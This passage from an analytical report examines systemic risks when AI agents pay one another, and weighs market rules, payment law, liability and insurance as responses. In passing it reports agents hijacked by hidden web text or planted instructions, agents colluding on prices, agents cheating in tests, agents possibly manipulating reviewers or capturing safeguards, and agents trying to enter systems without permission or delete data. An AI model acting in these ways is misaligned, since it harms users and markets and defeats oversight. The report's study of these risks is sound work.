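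| Cash shortages during the day | Agents that optimise timing, payment firms that set no limits | Payment systems and their members, central banks | One user's timing affects everyone's liquidity |
| Payments at machine speed | Agents and platforms that maximise speed, payment firms that don't restrain them | Payment firms and systems, users hit by spreading errors | Speed imposes costs on others |
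| More openings for attackers | Platforms that connect agents to many tools with weak controls | Users, payment firms and payment systems | Firms invest too little in resilience |

In every row of the matrix, much of the cost falls on people who don't cause the risk. The matrix is less useful for setting priorities, because it lists a market failure in all eleven cases and gives no probabilities or amounts.

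The cascade formula shows how large the gap in incentives could be. Suppose a failure costs the firm that causes it $1 and, with m at 0.9, leads to nine more failures that cost other firms $1 each. Preventing the first failure saves the market $10 but saves the firm only $1, so the firm won't spend $2 to prevent it. Nagaraj and Lee derive this kind of gap for defences against cyberattacks and find that it grows with the reach of the contagion.

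Chains weaken each vendor's incentive to check its work. Suppose the ten-step chain's final product is worth $10. If one vendor starts catching 90% of its own errors, the chain's success rate rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 15 cents to the final buyer. But a check that costs five cents would double the price of a five-cent file, and the agent that buys the file may not be able to tell whether the vendor ran the check.

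Competition may also make agents more alike. In the arithmetic market where agents paid for every token, only one agent's descendants remained at the end of most runs. Vendors who all look for the cheapest adequate model could also choose the same one. Ross and colleagues expect firms that want the best model to converge in a similar way, since each gains from using it and none is charged for the resulting loss of variety.

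Competition can also give firms a reason to use different models. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Raghavan in which a firm gains by being right when its competitors are wrong, so it may choose a less accurate model that makes different errors. This could happen among forecasters or traders. A vendor of electricity data has less to gain from being different, because its customers want the same correct prices from every vendor.

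### Reasons to doubt the danger

The market is still tiny, even on the most generous count of genuine trade. The concentration figures are also based on traffic that is largely operators paying themselves, so concentration among the facilitators that real customers use may be higher or lower than those figures.

The payments also don't form long chains. Ling and colleagues mapped who paid whom and found separate stars, each with many wallets paying one central seller. They found almost no routes from a buyer through one seller to another, and the typical pair of large sellers had no customers in common. A failure would have few paths to spread along, unless sellers pay their suppliers by card or subscription, which a blockchain doesn't record.

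Spending limits cap the direct losses. The consultancy can lose at most the $20 in its agent's wallet, and a million similar firms could together lose $20 million. But the limit applies only to payments. If the consultancy's client signs a million-dollar power contract because of a false price in a file, the loss isn't limited to the five cents the file cost. The sceptical case is therefore strong for payments but weaker for decisions based on what agents buy.

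There also appears to be no public record of a failure that spread through a whole market of paying agents. The OECD's entry from May 2026 identifies no specific malfunction or misuse. Measured losses are small, and Wang and colleagues report that failed x402 settlements cost facilitators about $5,800 in wasted fees in the last quarter of 2025. This record is only mildly reassuring, because a market without chains or large balances could hardly have produced a systemic failure, even if it had serious weaknesses.

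The evidence for the four mechanisms differs in quality. Researchers have measured the shared errors of real models and the concentration of real payment services. The evidence that errors spread along chains comes from laboratory tests, and the case for cascades between agents is mostly theoretical. A failure of shared infrastructure seems most likely to come first, since it requires no unusual behaviour by the agents. It would probably look like an ordinary outage, with agents unable to pay for a few hours.

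### What would show the risk growing

Total payment volume would be a poor warning signal, since operators can inflate it so cheaply. These measures would say more:

| Indicator | Latest reading | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money that reaches independent sellers | $0.2 million to $20 million on Base in nine months | Steady growth in the lower figure |
| Spending limits on agents' wallets | No public figures | Limits rise, or firms remove them |
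| Sellers that use their receipts to buy from other sellers | Very few | Longer chains, more shared suppliers |
| Failures caused by each failure (m) | Unknown | A rise towards 1, especially under stress |
| Largest facilitator's share | 64% on Base | A rise while genuine trade grows |
| Sellers with more than one facilitator | 7% | No increase as sales grow |
| Share of a day's payments in the busiest minute | No public figures | Sharper peaks at times that agents choose |

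The variety of models is harder to track. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers may overstate real diversity, and recommends measuring how models behave and checking the result against actual failures. Begin and colleagues propose that platforms monitor the effective number of independent agents, which was 1.4 for their ten copies and about 2.2 at the correlation between different models. Chen's results suggest also monitoring the share of test cases on which every model fails, which the average correlation can miss.

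Both measures would need to be weighted by how much money each model controls. Payment records can't provide those weights, because a blockchain shows which wallet paid but not which model chose the purchase.

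## Which market rules could contain these risks?

The consultancy can limit its own agent's wallet, but it can't control the thousand other agents that may buy the same faulty file. A marketplace, a protocol or a payment operator can set rules for all of them. How much those rules need to do depends on how closely the agents' market is tied to the rest of the economy.

### Should agents have a market of their own?

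*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies agent markets by how they arise and how permeable they are. Someone may design a market, or it may grow by accident as more firms use agents. Losses pass easily from a permeable market into the human economy, while an impermeable market contains them. Unless someone intervenes, the researchers expect an accidental and highly permeable market, in which agents take part in the ordinary economy. Trade on x402 already looks like this, since agents spend tokens that their owners can exchange for dollars.

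A separate currency for agents would be a partial barrier. The consultancy might turn $20 into credits that work only inside the market, and the operator could limit how quickly anyone converts credits back into dollars. A panic among agents would then reach the dollar economy slowly. But the data vendor must pay its bills in dollars, so limits on conversion make the market less attractive to it.

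Market designers could also aim for fairness. *Virtual Agent Economies* draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to describe a market in which every user's agent gets the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The result counts as fair if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. However, equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding, and people without agents can't bid.

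To bid sensibly for work, agents also need to estimate their own abilities accurately. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested six models on 93 software tasks. The models' estimates of their chances of success and of the computing they would use were both inaccurate, so auctions based on those estimates misallocated the work. Giving the models information from earlier experiments helped only modestly.

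In the same DeepMind paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "mission economies", in which the currency rewards progress towards a shared goal, and recommend small trials such as managing a university campus's energy use. They acknowledge that agents may find ways to earn the reward without serving the goal. Auctions and mission economies change what agents compete for, but neither would stop a false electricity price from spreading.

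### The leakage problem

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose containing harm by separating the agents' market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their payments, code and messages before these had any effect outside the market. The paper's main concern is that many limited agents might together become as capable as a general intelligence, but most of its rules would also suit an ordinary market.

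They concede that this creates a "leakage problem". An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel that allows this can also transmit harm. If the research agent can buy only simulated files, it can't mislead the consultancy's client, but it can't help the client either. Human checks don't fully resolve the conflict, because agents may produce more requests than people can review, or manipulate the reviewers.

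A practical market therefore has to let some things through. The operator can decide which agents may enter and how much each may spend.

### Limits that rise with testing

Suppose a marketplace lets a new agent spend $10 a day and a tested one $1,000, and requires human approval for larger sums. With $10 a day, the research agent can buy 200 five-cent files, which is plenty. A $400 subscription requires a tested agent, and a $5,000 dataset requires a person's approval. If an attacker hijacks an agent and nobody notices for three days, the attacker can take at most $30 from a new agent and $3,000 from a tested one.

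Principals already set limits of their own, but they have little reason to consider other people's losses. Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, express the choice of a limit B as a trade-off:

total cost = α / B^β + λ × B

The first term is the cost of interruptions, because an agent with a low limit must keep asking for permission. The constants α and β describe how large this cost is and how fast it falls as the limit rises. The second term is the expected loss, with λ as the cost of each extra dollar the agent can spend. The total is lowest at

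B = (αβ / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

With the invented values α = 20, β = 0.5 and λ = 1 cent, the best limit for the principal is $100. If a failure costs other people as much as it costs the principal, counting both losses doubles λ to 2 cents and lowers the best limit to $63. A marketplace that counted everyone's losses would therefore set a lower limit than the principal would.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) ties an agent's limits to its test results. Each agent gets separate scores for obeying constraints, resisting false information, and changing its behaviour when someone challenges it on ethical grounds. The lowest score determines its tier, so an excellent result on one test can't make up for a poor result on another. Higher tiers have larger budgets and allow riskier actions. The lowest working tier covers small, pre-approved tasks, while higher ones let an agent negotiate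 contracts, hire other agents and eventually modify itself.

In the simple scheme, an agent that passes once could keep its $1,000 limit forever. Baxi's scores shrink over time by a factor of e^(−λt), where λ is now the rate of decay. If an agent scores 0.8, its tier requires 0.6 and the rate is 5% a month, it drops out of the tier after about six months unless it passes again. Random audits can demote it sooner, and any change to the model's weights cancels the certificate. This last rule would stop a vendor from passing the tests with one model and then using a cheaper one. But many vendors rent their models from another company and can't inspect the weights.

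Nobody has tried the scheme in a real or simulated market. Baxi acknowledges that the audits are expensive and that the scheme covers only tasks whose results a machine can check, which would exclude the consultancy's note on Spanish electricity.

One of Baxi's three main proofs also appears to fail. It is meant to show that the market's average robustness, weighted by the money each agent has at stake, never falls as the market grows. But if an agent with a robustness score of 0.9 has $1,000 at stake, and another joins with a score of 0.5 and $100, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.86, even though both are within their limits.

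### One purchase split among many agents

Baxi's cap on losses and the simple scheme's cap both apply to each agent separately. A firm that wants to spend $5,000 without human approval can therefore divide the purchase among five tested agents or 500 new ones. Baxi's delegation rules prevent a weak agent from using a stronger agent's tier, but they don't limit what a group of agents can spend in total.

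Agents can exceed a shared limit without anyone intending it. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of 10. Each sees that it has spent nothing and spends 6, for a total of 12. One remedy is a shared ledger that checks the total before each payment. The other is a fixed quota of 5 each, which is simpler but prevents one agent from using what the other leaves unspent.

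Some protocols leave it to other software to add up what agents spend. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, a budget limits each grant of authority, but the protocol doesn't track the total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes budgets that can only shrink as one agent delegates to the next, with records that the agents don't control. Those records also have to survive technical faults, the subject of *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026). If an agent pays and then crashes before recording the payment, its replacement may pay again. Overspending is already a practical problem, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents.

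*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk $250,000 a day in losses it couldn't recover. When a supplier's price alert prompted the agents to buy at the same time, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. Exposure stayed within the limit with ten agents and reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

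A shared ledger prevented this. For each order, it set aside 52% of the value, enough to cover the unrecoverable loss nineteen times in twenty. It refused any order that would take the total set aside above $250,000, and no run exceeded that limit. The ledger also reduced how much an attacker could move by splitting a transfer into small orders. When an attacker split $1.5 million this way, all of it passed the individual checks, but only $459,000 passed the ledger.

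The ledger also blocked useful work. It approved all routine orders before the rush but only 14% of orders during it, and later orders had to wait for the budget to refill. When an outside authority could approve up to 50 exceptions per period, 93% of the later orders went through, but exposure rose by $75,000.

The ledger also depends on good estimates of loss. When a shared shock cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed room. Agents often react alike. In public test records that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed, a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

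To apply such a ledger, a marketplace has to know which agents belong to the same owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying the cryptographic identity of every agent, including those that other agents create, to a verified legal owner. An owner could still keep its daily total low by dividing a purchase among several companies or spreading it over five days.

### Charging for harm to outsiders

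Spending limits can't protect the households whose meter readings end up in a file sold for five cents. For this kind of harm, Tomašev and colleagues propose charges like the Pigouvian fees described earlier. Their example is a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with duplicate text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee the more its text resembles what is already there.

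Duplication is sometimes useful. If two vendors independently collect electricity prices, their files should be almost identical, and that agreement is good evidence that both are right. A fee on similarity between datasets would discourage this check.

The right size of a charge is hard to determine. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax below the true external cost leaves part of the harm unpriced. Even a low charge can change behaviour, though. In the earlier model of safety effort, a seller facing an effort cost of 2 makes the effort if it has to pay for just over 5% of the harm to third parties. If the effort costs 6, that share has to exceed 45%. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models AI-made content and finds that a flat fee is inefficient, because the charge should rise as the market becomes more saturated.

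Tomašev and colleagues also discuss a small tax on every interaction between agents. A tax of a tenth of a cent would add 2% to the price of the five-cent file, while an agent that sends a thousand requests would pay a dollar. This would discourage spam and rapid-fire trading, but careful buyers would also pay more to compare vendors or check samples. The tax would still charge almost nothing for the privacy loss from a single file.

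### Halts, approvals and emergency stops

Automatic checks can stop some misconduct before it reaches the market. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested two Claude models as traders in short simulated sessions. The models' only violations were orders that would have traded against their own offers, and two kinds of automatic check eliminated these. In *Institutional AI* (2026), enforcing rules during trading reduced collusion among model-run firms more than banning it in the firms' prompts did.

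Checks on individual orders can't prevent a crash caused by many agents whose orders are all valid. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a single headline crashed a simulated market in nearly every run with 400 agents, and mixing three models didn't prevent it. It took 1,500 agents to crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to trade the same stock on one model's decisions.

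*Distributional AGI Safety* describes circuit breakers that start with mild measures, such as higher fees or lower request limits for the fastest agents, and escalate to a pause of all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a sudden jump in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusually large share of resources.

A circuit breaker has to act quickly because it can't undo a final payment. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested one that halted all purchases when losses reached the company's limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker had instant information, but reached 2.2 times when that information was delayed by as long as the rush itself lasted, barely better than with no breaker. A halt also helps only if something changes while it lasts. If nobody corrects the false headline, the agents may start selling again as soon as trading resumes.

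Agents can learn to stay just below a fixed trigger for a halt, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. An attacker might also set off a halt on purpose. Payment counts would make a poor trigger on x402, because a million fake payments would use only about $2,600 in network fees at the costs Ling and colleagues calculated, and the facilitators would pay those fees.

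Human approval is better suited to rare, large payments. If four reviewers each need two minutes per payment, they can handle 960 payments spread over an eight-hour day. But if a shared signal produces 1,000 requests in the same minute, the last one waits more than eight hours. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that such delays can leave other payers short of cash and make hedges against price changes less effective. They also consider human review insufficient when many failures happen at once.

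An emergency stop, or kill switch, interrupts agents or payments before more transactions become final. Algorithmic trading has had such stops for years, but they rely on regulated intermediaries with clear control. That control may be harder to establish for a payment agent, which may operate across several platforms. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a central switch could become a single point of failure. If it breaks, nobody can stop the agents, and an attacker who gains control of it can shut down payments for everyone. They recommend distributing control across the payment system and containing a failure locally where possible, with full shutdown as a last resort. The operator also has to find any work that a stopped agent has passed to others, or that work will continue.

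| Rule | Failure it addresses | Information it needs | Who pays | How to evade it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate market | Losses that reach the human economy | Every channel in and out | Users, whose agents can do less | Trade outside the market | Proposal only |
| Entry tests and retests | Unsafe agents | Scores for the exact version in use | Agents' owners | Change models after the test | Tests exist, but nobody has tried Baxi's tiers |
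| Limit per agent | Hijacked or faulty agents | One agent's spending | Principals, through interruptions | Split the purchase | Failed in simulation when 50 agents bought together |
| Limit per owner | Joint overspending | Ownership and likely losses | Owners, through blocked orders | Use several companies or mislabel orders | Worked in simulation when loss estimates were right |
| Charge for external harm | Costs to outsiders | The size of the harm and its source | Sellers, and buyers through prices | Cause harm that nobody measures | Theory and a simulation of AI content |
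| Circuit breaker | Cascades | Live activity across the market | Honest traders who must wait | Stay below the trigger | Worked in simulation only with fast information |
| Human approval | Large mistakes | The purpose of each payment | Principals and waiting payees | Split the payment | Simulated only as a source of exceptions |
| Emergency stop | Failures already under way | A reliable alarm and clear authority | Everyone who uses the stopped service | Move to another platform | Used in algorithmic trading, unproven for agent payments |

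Each rule covers some risks that the others miss. A limit per owner would have stopped Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing agents, but it can't stop a thousand separate firms from overwhelming one vendor. A market-wide circuit breaker could stop them if it reacted in time. Deposits and escrow help with dishonest sellers, but they don't slow a rush by honest buyers.

### Why would a platform adopt costly rules?

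Many platforms earn more when more money passes through them. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI's checkout service in ChatGPT began charging 4% on sales led by agents in early 2026. At that rate, a marketplace with $1 million in daily sales earns $40,000. If a new rule blocks the 2% of sales that do harm and drives another 5% to a laxer rival, the marketplace loses $2,800 a day in fees, plus the cost of enforcing the rule. Most of the rule's benefit may go to people who never use the marketplace.

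Rules that protect buyers can recover their cost by attracting more buyers. In the single-round repair markets described earlier, no AI consumers traded without a rule, and all of them traded under liability. A platform paid by volume would have had good reason to introduce liability. But all the GPT consumers also traded under the weaker verifiability rule, with experts who intended to undertreat them. The platform would have earned as much from these consumers under verifiability as under liability, even though verifiability only made them willing to trade, while liability solved their problems.

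This incentive is much weaker for charges and circuit breakers, which mainly protect outsiders or the market as a whole. A platform that halts trading loses fees while its rival stays open. If the halt stops a cascade, the rival's customers benefit too, even though their platform gave up no fees. Platforms therefore face the same problem as the two sellers who both gave up their safety effort. *Virtual Agent Economies* makes a similar point about permeability, which people can change only by acting together.

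Baxi is more optimistic, and compares certified agents to regulated stock exchanges that exist alongside less regulated trading. Baxi argues that buyers with valuable work would prefer certified agents, so that part of the market would grow. This is plausible for a $5,000 dataset but much less so for a five-cent file. The argument also requires enough well-paid work for the higher tiers. Baxi acknowledges that new or highly concentrated markets may lack such work, and today's x402 market is both new and highly concentrated.

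One advantage of concentration is that it makes rules harder to escape. One facilitator handles most payments on Base, and few sellers use a second. Airre and Lijour note that facilitators can already screen payments against sanctions lists, so they could apply other rules at the same point. Facilitators would need better information to enforce a limit per owner, since they see wallets and may not know who owns them. Sellers could also switch facilitators if a rule became too expensive.

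Platforms could reduce this risk by writing a rule into a standard they all use, so that none loses customers by adopting it first. They could agree on the rule through the foundation that runs x402. A platform outside the agreement could still attract traders who wanted to avoid the rule. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent market to meet basic safety standards, leaving no safe havens for misaligned agents.

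A common set of rules would give great power to whoever controls it. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the system and disable its safeguards. Baxi sees risks in every way of setting entry thresholds. A central authority might favour established firms, coordinated voters might lower the thresholds, and agents might learn to manipulate an automatic formula. A large marketplace could also support strict entry tests because they keep out smaller competitors, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule makes anyone safer.

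## What should law and financial regulation require?

A marketplace with strict rules may lose customers to one without them, but a legislature can impose the same rules on both. Banks and courts already have to decide who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

### A dispute over $180

Suppose a woman accidentally deletes family photos from her phone. She tells a shopping agent to find a service that can recover them and to spend no more than $200. The agent pays $180 for a program that recovers photos but works only on computers, so it is useless to her.

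In a September 2026 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller distinguished assisted commerce, where an agent searches and the buyer stays in control, from delegated commerce, where the agent also pays (Daly, 2026, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*). He expects delegation to cause more unintended purchases and wants stronger safeguards for it.

If the agent used her US debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits her loss from unauthorized transfers, usually to $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone else started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. She gave the agent authority to spend $180, so the bank owes her nothing. The Act's procedure for correcting errors doesn't cover poor quality either.

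If the agent pays $380, it is less clear whether the payment was "authorized." Under the official commentary on the Act's regulation, a consumer who gives a card or password to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. Software isn't a legal person, so a court might treat the agent as her tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person she trusted. She would probably be liable either way. Her claim is much stronger if the bank issued the agent a credential with a $200 limit.

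The question is harder still when an agent is hijacked. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying something, the attacker never holds the user's card or password. The user authorized the agent but not the attacker, and there is no settled rule for which of these facts decides the matter.

If she paid with a US credit card, she can sometimes refuse to pay the card issuer because of a complaint against the seller. She must first try to settle with the seller, and she can withhold only what she still owes for the purchase. The seller must usually be in her state or within 100 miles of her home, a condition that is hard to apply to a website. Her complaint must also be valid, which it would be if the listing promised to recover photos from phones, but not if it said "computers only" and the agent missed it.

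Under EU law, a bank must refund, by the end of the next business day, any payment the customer did not consent to, and a record that someone used her credentials does not necessarily prove consent. She is still responsible for the $180 payment, because she agreed to it in advance. But for most online payments, EU law also requires the customer's approval to be linked to a specific amount and a specific payee. A person who sets a $200 limit and lets an agent shop overnight has approved neither. Payment firms can try to fit such purchases into an exemption, or treat them as payments that the seller initiates, but legislators did not write those provisions for a buyer's own agent.

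Her best remedy in the EU is against the seller. Consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For downloaded software, however, a buyer loses this right if she expressly agrees to immediate access and acknowledges that she will lose it. If the agent did this for her, a court would have to decide whether the consent was hers.

| How the agent paid | $180 for the useless program | $380, above her limit |
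|---|---|---|
| US debit card | She pays | She probably pays, unless the bank knew the limit |
| US credit card | She may be able to withhold payment if the seller misdescribed the program | She owes at most $50 if the agent had no real or apparent authority |
| EU card | The bank owes nothing, but she may be able to cancel the purchase | The bank must refund her if her consent stopped at $200 |
| Stablecoin | She pays and has to pursue the seller | Her wallet blocks the payment if she set the limit there, and otherwise she pays |

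The answer is least certain for stablecoins, because it is disputed whether the US Act covers them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the Act to them in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal in May.

Even a clear rule can't be applied without evidence of what happened. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Signed mandates could supply that record. They would settle the $380 case quickly, but in the $180 case they would only confirm that the payment was within the limit.

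The consultancy would have fewer protections than this shopper, since most of these rules apply only to consumers. In the US, a bank transfer order that passes a commercially reasonable security check usually binds a firm even if nobody there authorized it. Waller still sees purchases between businesses as a promising area for delegation, because firms already have approved suppliers and budgets that an agent can work within.

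### Can she recover the money from whoever runs the agent?

A human assistant who bought the wrong program would have broken the woman's instructions. Under agency law, an assistant has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, and nobody could reasonably believe she wanted software that doesn't work on phones. The purchase could still bind her through apparent authority, which depends on what she led the seller to believe. She could then claim the loss from the assistant.

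She can't claim it from the software, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. US statutes on electronic commerce also allow programs to form contracts that no human has reviewed. She is therefore bound by the purchase and has to claim from the company that runs the agent, whose terms of service probably limit what it owes her.

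In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that an exchange had no right to cancel trades between programs at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test works for programs that follow fixed instructions. But the developer of a language model knows nothing about any particular purchase, so a court applying the test would often find no relevant knowledge.

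Product liability doesn't help her either. US courts generally treat a product that is merely worthless as a matter for contract law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost private data, not for a wasted purchase price. She might have a claim if the program wiped the photos still on her computer.

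The agent's operator can often prevent such mistakes most cheaply. Suppose that one purchase in a hundred is useless in this way, an average loss of $1.80 per $180 purchase. A compatibility check that costs 10 cents and catches half of these mistakes would prevent 90 cents of that loss, but the operator gains little from the check unless it bears some of the loss. A workable rule would make the operator pay when a purchase contradicts an instruction on record, as "computers only" contradicts "my phone". Requiring a refund for every disappointing purchase would go too far, because no instruction can cover every preference. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this problem to contracts, which can't provide for every situation either.

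### Why the responsible party must have something to lose

Liability deters carelessness only if the careless party can pay. Steven Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* explains that a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause treats the harm as if it were no larger than those assets.

Suppose an operator has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves society $5,000 on average. An operator with $10,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only 0.5% of $10,000, or $50. If the operator must pay for any harm it causes, it needs at least $400,000 before the precaution is worth buying. If it must pay only when it was careless, the threshold falls to $200,000, because taking the precaution then removes its liability.

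Software makes this problem worse because one person with a laptop can run agents that serve thousands of customers. Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give agents an incentive to behave well. Possible answers include registration, legal personality and compulsory insurance.

Registration would tie every agent to an accountable person or firm. Someone harmed by an agent would know whom to sue, and a marketplace could add up the spending of all the agents one owner controls. Registering every copy of an agent would be wasteful, since each may make only a few five-cent purchases. Registering the owner would be enough if the owner's cryptographic key were used to authenticate each copy. Registration would identify who is liable but would not ensure that they can pay, since the registered owner may be a company with no money.

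With legal personality, an agent would own assets and be liable for its debts, much as a company is. This could help victims when nobody can tell who controls an agent, but it could also create the problem Shavell described. If an agent with $1,000 causes a $50,000 loss, its victims get $1,000, and the people who profited from it keep whatever they have already taken out. A minimum capital requirement would help, but a person can already get much the same result by letting an agent run an ordinary limited company. The European Parliament raised the possibility of a legal status for robots in 2017 but opposed the idea by 2020.

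Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If the market can't distinguish the machines that copy themselves fastest, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result is theoretical and extreme, and it doesn't depend on legal personality, but it is a reason to be wary of letting agents keep their earnings and decide how to reinvest them.

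Compulsory insurance deals with the lack of assets directly. In the example, an insurer that covers the full $1 million would charge a careless operator about $10,000 a year and a careful one about $5,000, before its own costs. The $2,000 precaution would then save the operator $5,000 in premiums. An operator that can't afford the premium would have to leave the market, which is a good outcome if its business isn't worth the harm it risks. But the insurer has to be able to observe the precaution. Otherwise it would charge careful and careless operators the same, and an operator protected from the loss would have no reason to be careful.

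Registration seems the most useful starting point, because an insurer needs to know whom it is insuring. The law could then require owners to carry insurance if their agents can do a lot of damage. Giving agents legal personality as well adds little except another way to limit the owner's liability.

### How an insurer could price an agent's behaviour

Insurers usually combine a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. In a standard formula, the weight on the customer's own record is

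n / (n + k)

where n is the amount of experience and k reflects how much chance affects the results. Suppose that k is 1,000 purchases, and an agent has made 3,000 with average losses of 20 cents each. Similar agents lose 60 cents. The agent's own record gets a weight of 75%, so the insurer expects it to lose 30 cents per purchase and bases the premium on that.

This method suits agents in one respect, because an active agent builds up in days a record that would take a human driver decades. But the record applies only to one version of the agent. If the owner switches to another model, n should go back to zero and the expected loss to 60 cents. Public safety tests can improve the starting estimate, but they can't replace claims data, since an agent's cheating in 4% of test scenarios doesn't mean that 4% of its purchases will cause a loss.

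Correlated claims are a harder problem because the insurer must hold enough capital to pay them all at once. If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 claim, its average loss is $100 per policy. If the claims are independent, it can expect close to 100 of them in most years. An additional 1% chance per year that a flaw in a popular model causes claims on 3,000 policies at once would add only $30 to the average loss per policy, but the insurer would need about $30 million ready in case it happened. If capital costs 8% a year, holding that amount would add another $240 per policy. The price would then rise from $100 to $370, although the average loss would rise by only 30%.

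Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to generative AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, issued exclusions with a January 2026 edition date that insurers may add to their policies. One removes general liability cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI, while a narrower one removes cover only for claims such as defamation. These exclusions have limited bearing on the $180 purchase, because general liability policies mainly cover physical damage, injury and a few wrongs such as libel. Purely financial losses from bad service usually come under professional or technology policies, which these exclusions don't change.

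Requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. Governments have dealt with similar risks by spreading the largest losses. US nuclear operators, for example, must buy private insurance and also contribute to a common pool after a severe accident. A pool for AI agents could encourage firms to diversify by charging more to those that rely on the same model, whereas a free government guarantee would discourage diversifying.

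### Who answers for a cartel that nobody ordered?

Price-fixing is easiest for the law to handle when agents arrange it by email. If the vending businesses in Andon Labs' simulation were real, their agents' messages about charging $2.50 would be evidence of an agreement. US courts have held companies liable for price-fixing by employees who disobeyed company policy. An owner who told an agent to maximise profit would have a weaker defence than those companies had.

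Liability is less simple when a firm hires its pricing agent from another company. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the collusion and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Public tests of AI agents could make the last condition much easier to prove. Given Claude Fable 5's record in Andon Labs' simulations, a firm that let it set prices without further checks could hardly claim that a cartel was unforeseeable. The tests would have to cover the version the firm used.

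Sellers may also share a pricing service. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It separately bans coercing others to follow the algorithm's prices, even without such an agreement.

Agents can also keep prices high without communicating. US law doesn't forbid competitors from independently following each other's prices, and EU law also requires some form of coordination. Courts have looked for a plan or an exchange of messages, but programs may not need either. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on trading programs that learned to avoid aggressive trading because it had produced bad results by chance. All of them earned more as a result. Their records would contain no threat or promise, because the programs had only stopped trying aggressive trades.

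The law could require firms to test pricing agents before use, keep their price histories and instructions, and change the agents' design when prices stay high for no apparent reason. An authority could order such a change without proving who intended what, and reserve fines for firms that ignored the order or the warning signs. This would be better than banning high prices set by agents, because authorities enforcing a ban would have to distinguish collusion from the prices that firms need to cover their overhead, which was difficult even in Karten and colleagues' simple market. It may also be unclear which seller to blame, as in Lee's mixed markets.

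### What authorities have done

Most of the binding rules on payments by AI agents come from laws written for other purposes, including the payment and competition laws above and new laws on stablecoins. The US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to back their coins one for one with safe assets. This should make a collapse less likely, though the law still lets issuers keep some reserves as bank deposits, the kind of asset that caused USDC's trouble in 2023.

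The international work specific to AI is voluntary. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published 12 draft practices for financial firms that adopt AI. They cover matters such as governance, data, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB (2026) said in its press release that the practices were not meant to set an international standard, and that it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models.

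The final report followed on 15 October, again with 12 voluntary practices. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on agentic AI after the consultation and warned that autonomous systems might take unauthorized actions or disrupt the infrastructure they connect to. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

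These practices cover how a bank manages its own AI, but they offer much less guidance on cases like that of the woman with the useless program, whose agent belongs to neither the bank nor the seller. Financial officials drew the same distinction on 16 November, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). They wanted institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy and to be able to check whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

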